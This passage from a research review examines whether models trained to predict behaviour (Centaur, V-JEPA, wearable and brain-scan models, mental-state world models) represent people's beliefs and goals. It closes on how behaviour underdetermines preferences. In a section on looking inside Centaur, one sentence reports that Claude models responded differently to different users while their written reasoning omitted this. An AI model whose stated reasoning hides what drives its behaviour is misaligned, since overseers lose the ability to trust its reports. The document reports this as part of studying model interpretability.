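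People tend to respond more slowly when they are undecided, and the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions accounted for more of the variation in nearly 4 million response times than the uncertainty in predictions from Llama or the cognitive models. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that this uncertainty comes from the same probabilities the researchers had already tested on choices. A model that predicts choices well should therefore do well here too. The result extends Centaur's predictive success to response times, but it doesn't show that Centaur needs more processing for decisions that take people more thought.

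### Predicting brain activity

The evidence about Centaur's internal activity comes from brain scans. In an existing dataset, 94 people each made 300 choices in the two-step task while being scanned. Binz and colleagues gave Centaur the text of these sessions and recorded its residual stream before each choice and after each outcome. They compressed the recordings with principal component analysis, keeping 95% of the variation, and used linear regression to predict each brain region's average activity from the compressed recordings. They fitted a separate regression for each participant and region on two blocks of the session and tested it on the third. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity, averaged over regions.

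Centaur's activations consistently predicted brain activity better than Llama's, even though Centaur was not trained on brain data. The researchers plotted this advantage layer by layer but did not state its size in the text. Da Pelo and colleagues put Centaur's highest correlation at about 0.37 and note that the gap between the two models narrows in deeper layers.

In a second dataset, five people read 1,000 six-word sentences. Centaur's correlations were 0.007 higher than Llama's when pooled across layers (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), but the difference was not significant in any single layer. This analysis was mainly a check that training on experiments had not damaged Llama's existing match with the brain. It does show that, but an improvement this small has little other importance.

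The result for the two-step task is harder to interpret. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that it mainly reflects the task. A brain and a model that both keep track of the two-step task must respond to the same events, such as the arrival of a reward. If training on Psych-101 made Centaur's activations follow those events more closely, the activations would predict brain activity better even if Centaur and the participants processed the events in entirely different ways.

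Binz and colleagues found that the internal variables of a conventional cognitive model predicted brain activity much less well than Centaur's activations did. But a model like that has only a few variables, while Centaur's activations contain thousands of numbers. A fairer comparison would give the regression a complete list of what happened on every trial, including which keys the participant pressed. If Centaur's activations still predicted brain activity better, they would have to contain more than a record of events. Even then, the regression would not show whether the extra information was the participant's expectation of a reward, her surprise or something else.

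Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that a match with brain scans is easy to get. They asked general-purpose language models to write down the activity of 14 brain regions at each step of the task, and the answers correlated with real scans at up to 0.93. However, the prompt included an example of typical activity in those regions. Some regions are always more active than others during the task, so a model could score well by repeating the example every time. Centaur's score instead depended on predicting when a given region's activity would rise and fall. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment is not a replication and that the example may explain part of the agreement.

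### Does Centaur use the task or only the choices?

A participant who has pressed the same key ten times in a row will probably press it again. A model could use habits like this to predict choices without any information about what the participant saw. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes two studies that found signs of such shortcuts. Liu and Ding removed the instructions from the transcripts, and Xie and Zhu reduced the transcripts to the participants' choices. Centaur kept most of its accuracy in both cases, though each study covered only four experiments.

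The result without instructions isn't very damaging. A transcript with dozens of trials shows how the task works, so the instructions are often redundant. Xie and Zhu's result is more serious, because a list of key presses contains nothing about what the participant saw or won.

Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut explanation on a larger scale, using eight smaller models they had trained on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur. They divided each transcript into instructions, stimuli, feedback and the participant's earlier choices, then removed information in stages. In one stage, they kept the sentences about stimuli and feedback but masked their content, replacing a small white triangle with "a shape" and an exact number of points with "some points".

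To measure the damage, they calculated how much of a model's advantage over random guessing remained:

$$R=\frac{\ln k-\text{error with the altered transcript}}{\ln k-\text{error with the full transcript}}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of possible responses, and $\ln k$ is the error from guessing at random. With two responses, guessing gives an error of 0.693. If a model's error is 0.45 with the full transcript and 0.50 without the instructions, then $R$ is 0.193/0.243, or about 0.79. The table shows the averages for 27 experiments.

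| What the transcript contained | $R$ |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, masked stimuli and feedback, choices | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and choices only | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions accounted for 12.5% of the total loss, masking the content of stimuli and feedback for 75.7%, and removing the masked sentences as well for 11.7%. Choices alone were enough on the two sequential-choice tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average across the 27 experiments. So the shortcut exists in some tasks but can't explain the models' success in most of them.

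The figure of 75.7% needs careful interpretation because two of the scores are negative. A model that had only lost information could still guess at random and get an $R$ of zero. A negative score means that the model made confident wrong predictions, probably because masked transcripts are unlike anything in its training data. Some of the loss may therefore come from this unfamiliarity rather than from the missing content. This makes accuracy that remains after masking more informative than accuracy that is lost, which supports Xie and Zhu on the tasks where their finding holds. Training new models on masked transcripts would give a fairer estimate of how much the choices alone can predict.

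In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of the earlier trials in two experiments. In the first, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the trials carries no information about the next answer. In the second, people choose between money now and more money later, and each offer depends on the previous answer. Shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions in the first experiment but did change them in the second, so the models were sensitive to order where it mattered. However, a model that ignored all earlier trials would also have passed the test in the first experiment, and there was only one experiment of each kind.

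### Small models and new experiments

Centaur's success on familiar experiments depends little on its size. In that study, Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models from four families, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. Training on Psych-101 lowered the error of a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528 on new participants. Using a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters instead lowered it by only another 0.019. Their reproduction of Centaur, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.524. Models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters could match that score with larger adapters than Centaur's, and a model with 3 billion parameters could match it with adapters of the same size.

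Eight closely comparable models differed by at most 0.028 on familiar experiments, but they differed by 0.244 on 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, where the largest model in each family did best. All fourteen models beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had no training on psychology experiments when tested on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on new ones.

This difference matters for the hypothesis that prediction yields general representations. A small model could predict familiar experiments well by learning separate regularities for each one, which would help little elsewhere, whereas a representation shared across tasks should also help with new experiments. The better transfer of larger models is compatible with a shared representation. However, their advantage on new experiments existed before training on Psych-101 and shrank slightly afterwards, so much of it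 seems to come from what they had already learned from text.

### What Psych-201 adds

The 18 new experiments came from Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101. It contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants and covers a wider range of ages, nationalities and tasks than Psych-101. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* and used it to test how well many language models predict people's behaviour without being trained on experiments.

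Base models, which have only learned to predict text, consistently did better than versions of the same models with further training. Performance fell by an average of 0.11 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$) after training to follow instructions, 0.14 after training to reason step by step and 0.07 after training to process images. The effects are small, but they appeared in almost every comparison and are growing. In the Qwen family, the drop from instruction training grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, although the base models kept improving.

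Binz and colleagues suggest that assistants predict behaviour less well because developers train them to give correct answers, while people make characteristic mistakes. This fits the finding that predictions worsened most in experiments on language and reasoning. The results also fit the idea that learning to predict text teaches a model something about how people behave, since later training for other purposes makes its predictions worse. Because the results concern only the models' predictions, they do not show whether the further training changes representations of people or just how the models use them.

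Further training does not have to make a model less human-like. On tasks from Psych-201 that were not in its training data, Centaur's predictions improved by an average $d$ of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. This is compatible with Oh and Gobet's finding that only three of fourteen smaller models beat the best base model on new experiments, because the studies use different baselines. Binz and colleagues compare each model with its own base model, and presumably did the same for Centaur, while Oh and Gobet compared all their models with the best base model in the study, whatever its size.

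A small model's error on new experiments could, for example, fall from 1.10 to 1.00 after training on Psych-101 and still be higher than that of the untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was 0.869. Centaur is also five times the size of the largest model that Oh and Gobet trained, and their results suggest that larger models transfer better. The two findings are therefore compatible. Training on experiments can help with new tasks, but training a small model may help less than starting with a larger one.

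### Predicting a person and predicting a population

Mental states belong to individuals, so a model that represents them should predict how one person will differ from another. In the Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues tested whether describing the participant improves prediction. They began each transcript with a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. The effect was negligible, with $d$ between −0.02 and 0.02. Restricting the test to developmental experiments, where age is known to matter, made no difference.

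These descriptions mostly contain lasting traits, such as the demographic attributes that researchers have decoded from chat models. They may also be redundant in this test, since the transcript already shows what the participant did on earlier trials. Someone who has turned down five gambles is probably cautious, whatever her age. The description should matter most for a participant's first response, so it would be better to measure its effect there.

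Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *BehaviorBench* that Centaur reproduces the behaviour of a population much better than that of individuals. They tested 20 models on economic games, personality surveys and related tasks. Centaur ranked second for how closely its answers matched the spread of human answers, but 18th for predicting individuals. Its answers varied 93% as much as people's, compared with 53% to 70% for leading general-purpose models.

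A model can match a population's answers without any information about the individuals. If 70 out of 100 people choose A and the rest choose B, a model can reproduce this split by choosing A for a random 70 people. It would be right about an individual in 58% of cases on average ($0.7^2+0.3^2$). A model that always answered A would be right in 70% of cases, despite reproducing none of the variation. Centaur's low rank for individuals may therefore come partly from the variety of its answers. Centaur was also tested on unfamiliar tasks, often with little information about the person, while the transcripts in Psych-101 usually contain many earlier choices.

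More behavioural data may not solve this problem. Huang and colleagues trained two general-purpose models on about 650,000 examples from games, surveys and research papers. The models' match with populations improved by 46 to 63%, but their predictions of individuals improved by only 4 to 12%. The researchers also tested Socrates, a group of models trained on social-science surveys, which generally had trouble predicting individuals too. Be.FM extends the same approach to behavioural economics and the scientific literature on behaviour, and HumanLLM extends it to social media.

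Another obstacle is that neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 follows the same person across experiments, as Oh and Gobet point out. Researchers therefore can't use these datasets to test whether a model can apply what it has learned about a person in one task to another. For example, they can't test whether a model given data on someone's cautious gambling choices predicts that she will be cautious in a bandit task too.

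### Prediction and explanation

Some critics accept that Centaur predicts behaviour well but question what that achieves. Orr and colleagues call it a model of behaviour without cognition. They contrast it with cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, computer models that specify how memory, learning and other processes work. The mechanisms in these models rule out some patterns of behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a model like Centaur could learn to predict data in which they did. And if Centaur's predictions had failed, it would have been unclear which psychological assumption was wrong.

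They also point out that Centaur and the participants did different tasks. For example, a participant may have to press a key quickly when a colour appears, while Centaur receives a sentence about the colour. Nobody had tested whether people behave the same way when given the text version. This objection applies to any attempt to infer human mental processes from Centaur, however accurate its predictions.

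Binz and colleagues had already offered a partial answer by using Centaur to find an explanation that people can understand. In the experiment they chose, participants compare two products using positive or negative ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A separate language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only in a tie. This rule described the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur.

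The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, the participant had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. (The motive is the researchers' interpretation.) They replaced the strict rule with a score that combines both considerations:

$$\text{score}(x)=\sigma\,(x_1+0.5\,x_2+0.25\,x_3+0.125\,x_4)+(1-\sigma)\,(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4).$$

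Here $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the ratings, from the best expert to the worst, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and $\sigma$ is how much weight a person gives to the quality of the experts. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the second and third like product B. The strict rule always favours B. With $\sigma=0.9$, A scores 1 and B scores 0.875, so A is more likely to be chosen. With $\sigma=0.5$, B scores 1.375 and is more likely to be chosen.

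On a measure that combines error with a penalty for extra parameters, the new model scored 71.7, compared with 181.7 for the strict rule and 72.5 for Centaur. It predicted these choices about as well as Centaur, using a formula that people can inspect. The researchers developed and tested it on the same participants, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. The example shows that an accurate model can help people find explanations even if it contains none they can read. Another system, GeCCo, omits the fine-tuning and has a language model write cognitive models as computer code. According to Oh and Gobet, these models matched or exceeded Centaur and the best models made by hand.

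Oh and Gobet themselves defend a more limited use of models like Centaur. They agree that such models don't explain how people make choices, but propose using them to estimate how predictable the choices are. If a psychological theory predicts choices much less accurately than the model does, the theory must have missed some regularity. Their results suggest that these estimates can be trusted only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

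Da Pelo and colleagues argue that even Centaur's predictions are less special than they appear. They tested five general-purpose language models on the two-step task without training them on psychology experiments. The models' errors were between 0.54 and 0.58, not far from Centaur's 0.51. But the models had access to which options would bring a reward on the current trial, which no participant could know. When the researchers withheld this information from two of the models, their errors rose to 0.669 and 0.688, almost the same as the 0.693 that random guessing would give. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary language models can predict people as well as Centaur does.

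### Looking inside

The same study rates how closely Centaur's mechanisms resemble those that theories of the two-step task require. Da Pelo and colleagues credit it with keeping information available throughout a session. They give it no credit for learning from each outcome, because its parameters don't change while it is in use, or for planning, because it has no explicit representation of where each choice leads.

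These ratings are based on Centaur's design, not on an examination of its activations. The small transformers trained on hidden Markov models had no built-in belief states either, but learned to represent them. Large language models can also form belief states about an unfamiliar process without changing their parameters. Centaur might track the expected reward of each option in its activations. That would undermine the claim that Centaur neither learns from outcomes nor plans, though it would not make Centaur work like a brain.

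Binz and colleagues list studying Centaur's internal representations as future work and suggest sparse autoencoders as one method. A year later, Oh and Gobet still considered it an open question whether training on behaviour brings these models closer to the processes behind it. They mention one related result from Zhu and colleagues, who trained a model to write out its reasoning before predicting risky choices and found that this reasoning causally affected the accuracy of its predictions. But written reasoning can omit things that affect a model's behaviour, as it did when Claude models responded differently to different users, so it can't replace examining the activations.

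A bandit task would be a natural place to begin. Researchers could use a participant's choices to estimate how much reward she expected from each option, and train a probe to recover those expectations from Centaur's activations. They could then change the activations along the directions the probe identified and see whether the predicted choice changed accordingly.

Even if this worked, it might not show that Centaur represents the participant's beliefs. Up to each choice, the transcript contains what the participant has seen, so Centaur could keep its own estimate of the rewards and predict that she will act on it. In the story about Noor, the reader knows about the almond milk but Noor doesn't. An equivalent transcript for Centaur would reveal that the better option has changed, before the participant could have found this out. If Centaur represents her expectations separately from the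 facts, it should still predict that she will choose the option that used to be better.

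## Models trained on video, wearable sensors and brain scans

Language models, including Centaur, may have inherited their concepts of mental states from human writing. A network trained only on video, sensor readings or brain scans could not have done so. Some video models seem to have learned about solid objects from such data, so they might also learn about people.

### Predicting video without predicting pixels

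V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. It doesn't predict the missing pixels, many of which are unpredictable, like the exact position of every leaf on a tree in the wind. It predicts a representation of the missing part instead. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a representation. A second network, the predictor, uses this to predict the representation of the hidden part. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, give the training error as

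$$\big\|\,p\big(f(V)\big)-\bar f(H)\,\big\|_1.$$

Here $V$ is the visible part, $H$ is the hidden part, $f$ is the encoder and $p$ is the predictor. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The target comes from $\bar f$, a copy of the encoder whose parameters slowly follow those of the original. Without a precaution like this, the encoder could reduce the error to zero by giving every video the same representation.

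Because the encoder and predictor train together, the encoder can drop unpredictable details and keep whatever helps to predict the hidden part. If a woman reaches for a cup, her goal is a good candidate to keep, since it affects where her hand will go. But goals are less useful in V-JEPA's training, which normally hides one region of the picture for the whole clip and shows the model everything around it, including later frames. The model can often fill in the start of a reach from frames that show how the reach ended. When Garrido and colleagues also hid the last quarter of each clip, so that training included predicting the future, the model did slightly worse on a test of physics.

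### Testing for intuitive physics

Psychologists study what babies know about objects by showing them possible and impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and either reappears or vanishes. If babies look longer at the impossible event, psychologists infer that the babies expected something else. Garrido and colleagues adapted this method, called violation of expectation, for V-JEPA. They gave the model the first frames of a video, had it predict representations of the later frames, and measured the prediction error, which they call surprise. For each pair of videos, they counted the model as right if the error was larger for the impossible one. The test required no labels or further training.

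V-JEPA was right on 98% of the pairs in the IntPhys test, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab, where guessing would give 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but newer versions have since replaced both. The researchers used the context length that gave the highest score for each model and physical property, so these are best-case figures.

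The results also varied by property. In IntPhys, a smaller V-JEPA got 85.7% of the object permanence pairs right, compared with 51.4% for untrained networks. Across the three tests, it did not do significantly better than untrained networks on solidity (whether objects pass through one another), collisions or constant colour. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects are too rare in the training videos. They also point out that V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time.

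The amount of video mattered less than its content. A version trained on 128 hours of tutorials, such as cooking videos, still got over 70% of pairs right for every property the researchers considered. Another version, trained on short clips of simple actions such as throwing something, scored close to chance.

Later work has cast doubt on how much physics these models learn. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) used IntPhys 2, a harder test with moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural obstructions. The version of V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials got 54% right. A successor trained on over a million hours got 52%, while people got 96%. Su and colleagues also trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, and it got 50%. V-JEPA's earlier success therefore seems to depend on simple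 scenes.

A model can also get the right answer because of prediction errors in the wrong part of the video. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation becomes visible, then compared the prediction error there with the average over the whole predicted video. The two measures disagreed on 28.7% of one set of 150 pairs, but the model was at an early stage of training and got fewer than half the pairs right on either measure, so the disagreement could be mostly noise. The results are more worrying for the model that Su and colleagues had trained, which scored about 80% by the whole-video measure but only 54% at the violation on pairs that tested whether objects move continuously. A larger V-JEPA trained on internet video scored about 68% by the whole-video measure and 73% at the violation.

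Xu and Cai also found an example in which three models had a larger error for the possible event. Their untested explanation is that the object moved in the possible version and stayed still in the impossible one. This would be a bigger problem in tests about people, because someone who changes her mind usually changes direction too. Both versions of the video would need to contain the same amount of movement. Otherwise, high "surprise" might only mean that there was more movement to predict.

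### From objects to people

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 868 hours of video from children's head cameras. The model receives one frame and a tenth of the pixels from another frame a fraction of a second later, and it predicts the missing pixels. In a test where a hand moves one or two objects, it was right nearly 100% of the time in most categories. The result suggests that predicting pixels can be enough for some physical tasks, even though VideoMAEv2 did badly on others.

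Several of the model's attention heads followed the hand while the model predicted how an object would move. The model therefore seems to use the hand as a cause of the object's movement, but this isn't evidence that it represents what the person wants. The researchers gave it the hand's new position, so it only had to predict what would happen to the object. The person's goal would matter more if the model had to predict where the hand would go.

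*V-JEPA 2* (2025) comes closer to this by using its pretrained model to predict what someone in a video will do next, a task called action anticipation. But a model can often make such predictions from the situation alone. A person holding a knife over an onion will probably chop it, and a model can learn this without representing that she wants soup.

The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) and *AGENT* (2021) are tests that are harder to pass by recognising familiar situations. Both use animations of simple agents, based on experiments with infants and young children. According to *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), each BIB episode starts with eight trials that show how an agent behaves. A ninth trial then shows either plausible or implausible behaviour, and a model has to judge which it is.

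Suppose an agent goes round a wall eight times to reach an object, and then the wall disappears. If the agent wants the object, it should now go straight to it, although it has never done so before. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, infants were surprised when an agent repeated a familiar action that had become inefficient. A model that had only learned to predict repeated actions would predict another detour. BIB also tests whether a model predicts that an agent will keep its preference for an object, that different agents will have different preferences, and that an agent will choose something else if its favourite is out of reach. The fifth set of tasks covers actions that are only a means to an end.

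Two of AGENT's four scenarios, about preferences and efficient action, resemble parts of BIB. In the third, an agent's movements are the only clue to an obstacle that the viewer can't see. The fourth is about effort and reward, since an agent that works hard to reach an object probably values it highly. AGENT particularly emphasises generalisation, so a model has to apply what it has learned to new agents and situations.

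Learned predictors did not do well. The deep-learning models tested in the BIB paper failed to reason as infants do. AGENT compared a neural network based on ToMnet with a model that had planning built in, and concluded that a model needs some representation of how agents plan, whether learned or built in. The 2022 paper on solving BIB also used a model with built-in structure, which treats an agent's behaviour over several trials as the result of hidden causes. This helps explain the test, but it doesn't show that prediction alone would produce such a representation.

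V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 and comparable video models appear to have no published results on BIB or AGENT. The studies by Garrido, Su, Xu, Aw and their colleagues tested only physics and other basic visual skills. Testing the models on these benchmarks might require changing them, because eight trials would not fit into the few seconds of video that the original V-JEPA can process at once. Even a high score would not show whether a model represents beliefs, because neither benchmark includes a false-belief task. It is therefore unknown whether video models represent goals, and even less is known about whether they represent beliefs.

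### Wearable sensors

Wearable devices can follow a person for months, so they record much more behaviour than a short video does. *Beyond Sensor Data*, a 2025 paper from Apple, describes a model trained on more than 2.5 billion hours of behavioural data from the wearables of about 162,000 people. Researchers tested it on 57 health-related tasks, some about lasting characteristics of a person and others about states that change over time. It did particularly well on tasks closely tied to behaviour, such as predicting sleep. Sleep is a bodily state that changes from hour to hour, and we can infer little from it about what a person believes or wants.

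Lasting traits can also make it look as if a model has detected a passing state. Suppose Ann is stressed on 80% of days and Ben on 20%, and a model uses data from their watches to classify each day as stressful or not. If the data cover the same number of days for each person, half of all the days are stressful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model that could only identify the wearer would label all of Ann's days stressful and all of Ben's not stressful, and would be right 80% of the time without detecting anything about a particular day. A fair test would therefore measure whether the model can separate Ann's stressful days from her calm ones.

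### Learning from brain scans

Brain scans are closer to mental states than behaviour is, though they are still indirect. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which reflect the activity of brain cells. Scanning is expensive, so a typical study has few participants. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Brain Dynamics from Broad Neuroimaging Data*, tried to solve this problem by pretraining on 34 combined datasets, with 11,980 scanning runs from 1,726 people. They summarised the brain at each moment as the activity of 1,024 networks, and compared four kinds of pretraining, all of which had the model reconstruct brain activity. In the best one, which was the most like language modelling, a transformer predicts the last moment of a sequence from the moments before it.

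Next, the researchers fine-tuned this model to recognise 20 "mental states" in a new dataset, using labelled scans from 1 to 48 people. They tested it on 20 other people. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| People with labelled scans | Linear classifier | Small network, no pretraining | Pretrained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.2% | 53.5% | 64.1% |
| 3 | 29.0% | 54.1% | 81.2% |
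| 12 | 46.3% | 56.0% | 90.1% |
| 48 | 51.9% | 50.2% | 94.8% |

With labels from only three people, the pretrained transformer did far better than the other two models did with labels from 48. It also did best on a second dataset, reaching 90.0% with labels from 11 people. The only exception was macro-F1 with labels from one person, where the small network scored higher (59.0% compared with 51.4%), so the transformer's advantage in that case came mainly from the more common states.

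However, the table compares a pretrained transformer with simpler models, so some of the transformer's advantage may come from its architecture. Training the same transformer from scratch would show how much pretraining contributes. Fine-tuning also changed every parameter of the model, so the results don't show whether the states were easy to decode after pretraining alone. A probe on the pretrained network, before fine-tuning, would test this.

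The larger problem is that the "mental states" here are experimental conditions or whole tasks. The 20 states in the first dataset are rest and 19 conditions from seven tasks, and in the second dataset each of 26 tasks counts as one state. The model may therefore be detecting what a participant is looking at or doing with her hands. Its decisions depended strongly on visual regions at the back and underside of the brain, and on regions that control movement and process touch. Thomas and colleagues show that predicting brain activity produces representations that transfer to new people and datasets, but there is little reason to think that these representations capture participants' beliefs or desires.

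They also started from GPT-2 and BERT, two language models already trained on text, and continued the training on brain scans, but this didn't meaningfully improve predictions of brain activity. What the language models had learned from text therefore didn't help with this task, even though the activations of models like Centaur can be used to predict some brain activity.

*BrainLM* (Ortega Caro, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) used more data from fewer sources. It trained a transformer on 61,038 recordings from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, by hiding pieces of the signal and having the model reconstruct them. The model explained 46% of the variation in the hidden pieces on new recordings from the same study, and 28% on recordings from another project with different participants and scanning settings.

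BrainLM was much less successful at predicting future activity than at filling in gaps. The difference is understandable, because a model that fills in a gap can use what related brain regions were doing at the same moment. After fine-tuning, the largest version explained about 10% of the variation over the next 20 time steps in the UK Biobank and 6% in the other project. Pretraining still helped, as the smallest version explained 8.6% of the variation in future activity with pretraining and 1.2% without it. The study of the 20 mental states doesn't include a comparison like this, of the same design with and without pretraining.

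Ortega Caro and colleagues then fine-tuned BrainLM to estimate people's age, neuroticism, and scores for anxiety and post-traumatic stress. It had a lower error than every other method they tried. For anxiety, its mean squared error was 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.081 for the best alternative. An error of 0.073 means that the estimates were typically off by about 0.27. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.083 if the true scores were spread evenly over the scale. The real scores may be distributed differently, but the comparison doesn't include a method that always gives the average, so it is hard to tell how much BrainLM has learned about anxiety. Age and neuroticism are lasting traits, and a questionnaire score for anxiety describes how somebody has been in general, so these results don't show that BrainLM can follow a person's thoughts or feelings from one moment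 to the next.

### Building mental states into the model

In 2026, several groups proposed models with explicit variables for mental states, instead of relying on training to produce them. The proposals extend world models, which represent the current state of an environment and predict how it will change. *Human-Oriented World Model* (Hou, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these proposals. Fei and Zhao's version represents physical and mental states together and simulates how both would change after different actions. Ding and colleagues' version uses a person's history to predict what would happen to them under different decisions or kinds of support.

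Wang and Tong (2026), in *Beyond Large Language Models*, have built and tested a system of this kind. For each event in a story, it generates up to three ways in which a character might interpret what happened. It then scores 40 mental factors for each interpretation and predicts what the character will do. Earlier events continue to influence later ones through a weighted average. If $m_{\text{now}}$ is the score for some factor from the current event and $m_{\text{past}}$ is its average over past events, the final score is

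$$m=(1-\lambda)\,m_{\text{now}}+\lambda\,m_{\text{past}},\qquad \lambda\le 0.5.$$

For example, if a remark would normally cause anger of 0.2 but past events average 0.8, then with $\lambda=0.5$ the character's anger is 0.5. More important events fade more slowly, and those of the greatest importance keep 61% of their weight after 30 days. The researchers chose these rules, so the system did not learn from data how long past events affect a character.

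Wang and Tong report that the system got 96.5% of 1,420 questions right on DynToM, a test of how characters' mental states change, compared with 84.4% for the best general-purpose language model they tried. On a test they built, it made correct predictions for 95.0% of events, compared with 73.8% for the same language model. When they removed the components that represent a character's fixed ideas about herself and the world, its score fell to 62.0%. They take this as evidence that the components are important, but 62.0% is well below the language model's score, so removing them may simply have broken the system.

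These results are about text. Wang and Tong acknowledge that a language model constructs the interpretations, computes the mental factors and simulates how they change. Despite the paper's title, the system therefore does not go beyond language models in the sense relevant here, and its concepts of mental states come from human writing and the psychological theories its designers used. Wang and Tong leave learned neural representations of these states to future work.

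The Human-Oriented World Model is a design, and Hou and colleagues report no experiments. It would combine movement records, people's own reports and other observations to track a person over many encounters. One of their examples is an assistant for badminton practice. A player's unsteady movements may mean that she is tired, that the exercise is harder than usual, or that she always moves that way. The system would compare new observations with its predictions from her earlier sessions, update its estimate of her state, and use that estimate to predict how she will do in the next exercise. The design distinguishes the player's own beliefs, which can be part of her state, from the system's uncertain estimate of that state.

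Hou and colleagues also propose comparing three models to separate traits from states, the problem that arose with Ann's and Ben's watches. The first would use only how people in general behave, the second would also use the player's usual level, and the third would use how her performance tends to change, for instance after a rest. If the third predicted her next exercise better than the second, it would have learned something about her beyond her average. But Hou and colleagues say that researchers need an independent measure of someone's state before they can claim to have estimated it accurately. If they can observe only what the player does next, they can test whether the estimate improves predictions, but not whether it is correct.

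## What behaviour leaves undetermined about beliefs and goals

The badminton player is one case of a general problem that more data would only partly solve. Different combinations of belief, desire and rationality can lead to the same behaviour, so a model could predict someone perfectly and still represent their mind wrongly or not at all. In principle, this is the most serious objection to the hypothesis, because it doesn't depend on the weaknesses of any one network or experiment.

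### Two women and two cafés

A woman walks past café A and goes on to café B, although the extra walk lowers her enjoyment by 1 point. She could be Mia, who values a visit to A at 5 points and to B at 10, and knows that A is open. For Mia, stopping at A is worth 5 and walking on is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Or she could be Lena, who values A at 10 and B at 6 but thinks there is only a 0.4 chance that A is open. For Lena, stopping is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 and walking on is worth 6 − 1 = 5. Both women go to B, Mia because she prefers it and Lena because she believes A is probably closed. If they saw an "open" sign in the window of café A, Lena would stop there and Mia would still walk on.

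| | Worth of stopping at A | Worth of walking on to B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, no sign | 5 | 9 | B |
| Lena, no sign | 4 | 5 | B |
| Mia, sign | 5 | 9 | B |
| Lena, sign | 10 | 5 | A |

Some changes of circumstance would be less informative than the sign. If café B moved further away, Lena would give up on it sooner than Mia, so changing the distance would also distinguish the two women. But if Lena valued A at 12.5 and B at 10, stopping at A would be worth 0.4 × 12.5 = 5 to her, the same as to Mia, and the two women would make the same choice at every distance. Changing the distance reveals only the product of how much a woman likes A and how likely she thinks it is to be open. Separating these two factors requires something that changes her belief but not her desire, as the sign does.

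Even people's responses to the sign don't fully reveal their beliefs and goals. Vera has Lena's tastes and knows that A is open, but she goes to B out of habit, walking past the sign just as Mia does.

Real people are also less consistent than these three women, and researchers explain the inconsistency in different ways. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices. The two fields often use the same formula, which for the cafés is

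$$P(\text{B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_B-v_A)/\sigma}}.$$

Here $v_A$ is the worth of stopping at A, $v_B$ is the worth of walking on, and $\sigma$ measures how erratic the choices are. The economists' models assume that people always choose what is best for them, partly for reasons an observer can't see, such as a sore foot. In inverse reinforcement learning, the computer scientists' method for inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour, the formula reflects a preference for varying one's choices. Both explanations predict the same probabilities, so choices alone can't show which is right. The formula also adds another unknown, $\sigma$. If it is 4 for Mia and 1 for Lena, both women go to B on 73% of mornings without a sign.

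### Any goal fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed how far this ambiguity goes. In the paper, a person's policy, $\pi$, is what she would do in every situation. Her reward function, $R$, is how much she values each action in each situation. A planner, $p$, turns the reward function into the policy, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The planner includes all her biases and limitations, so Lena's doubt about the café would be part of it.

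Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer knows a person's whole policy $\pi$ and can therefore predict everything the person will do. The observer then tries to decompose $\pi$ into a reward function and a planner, which maps reward functions to policies. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with $\pi$, given a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce $\pi$.

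| Planner | Reward function | Resulting account of the walk to B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always produces $\pi$ | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and just walks to B |
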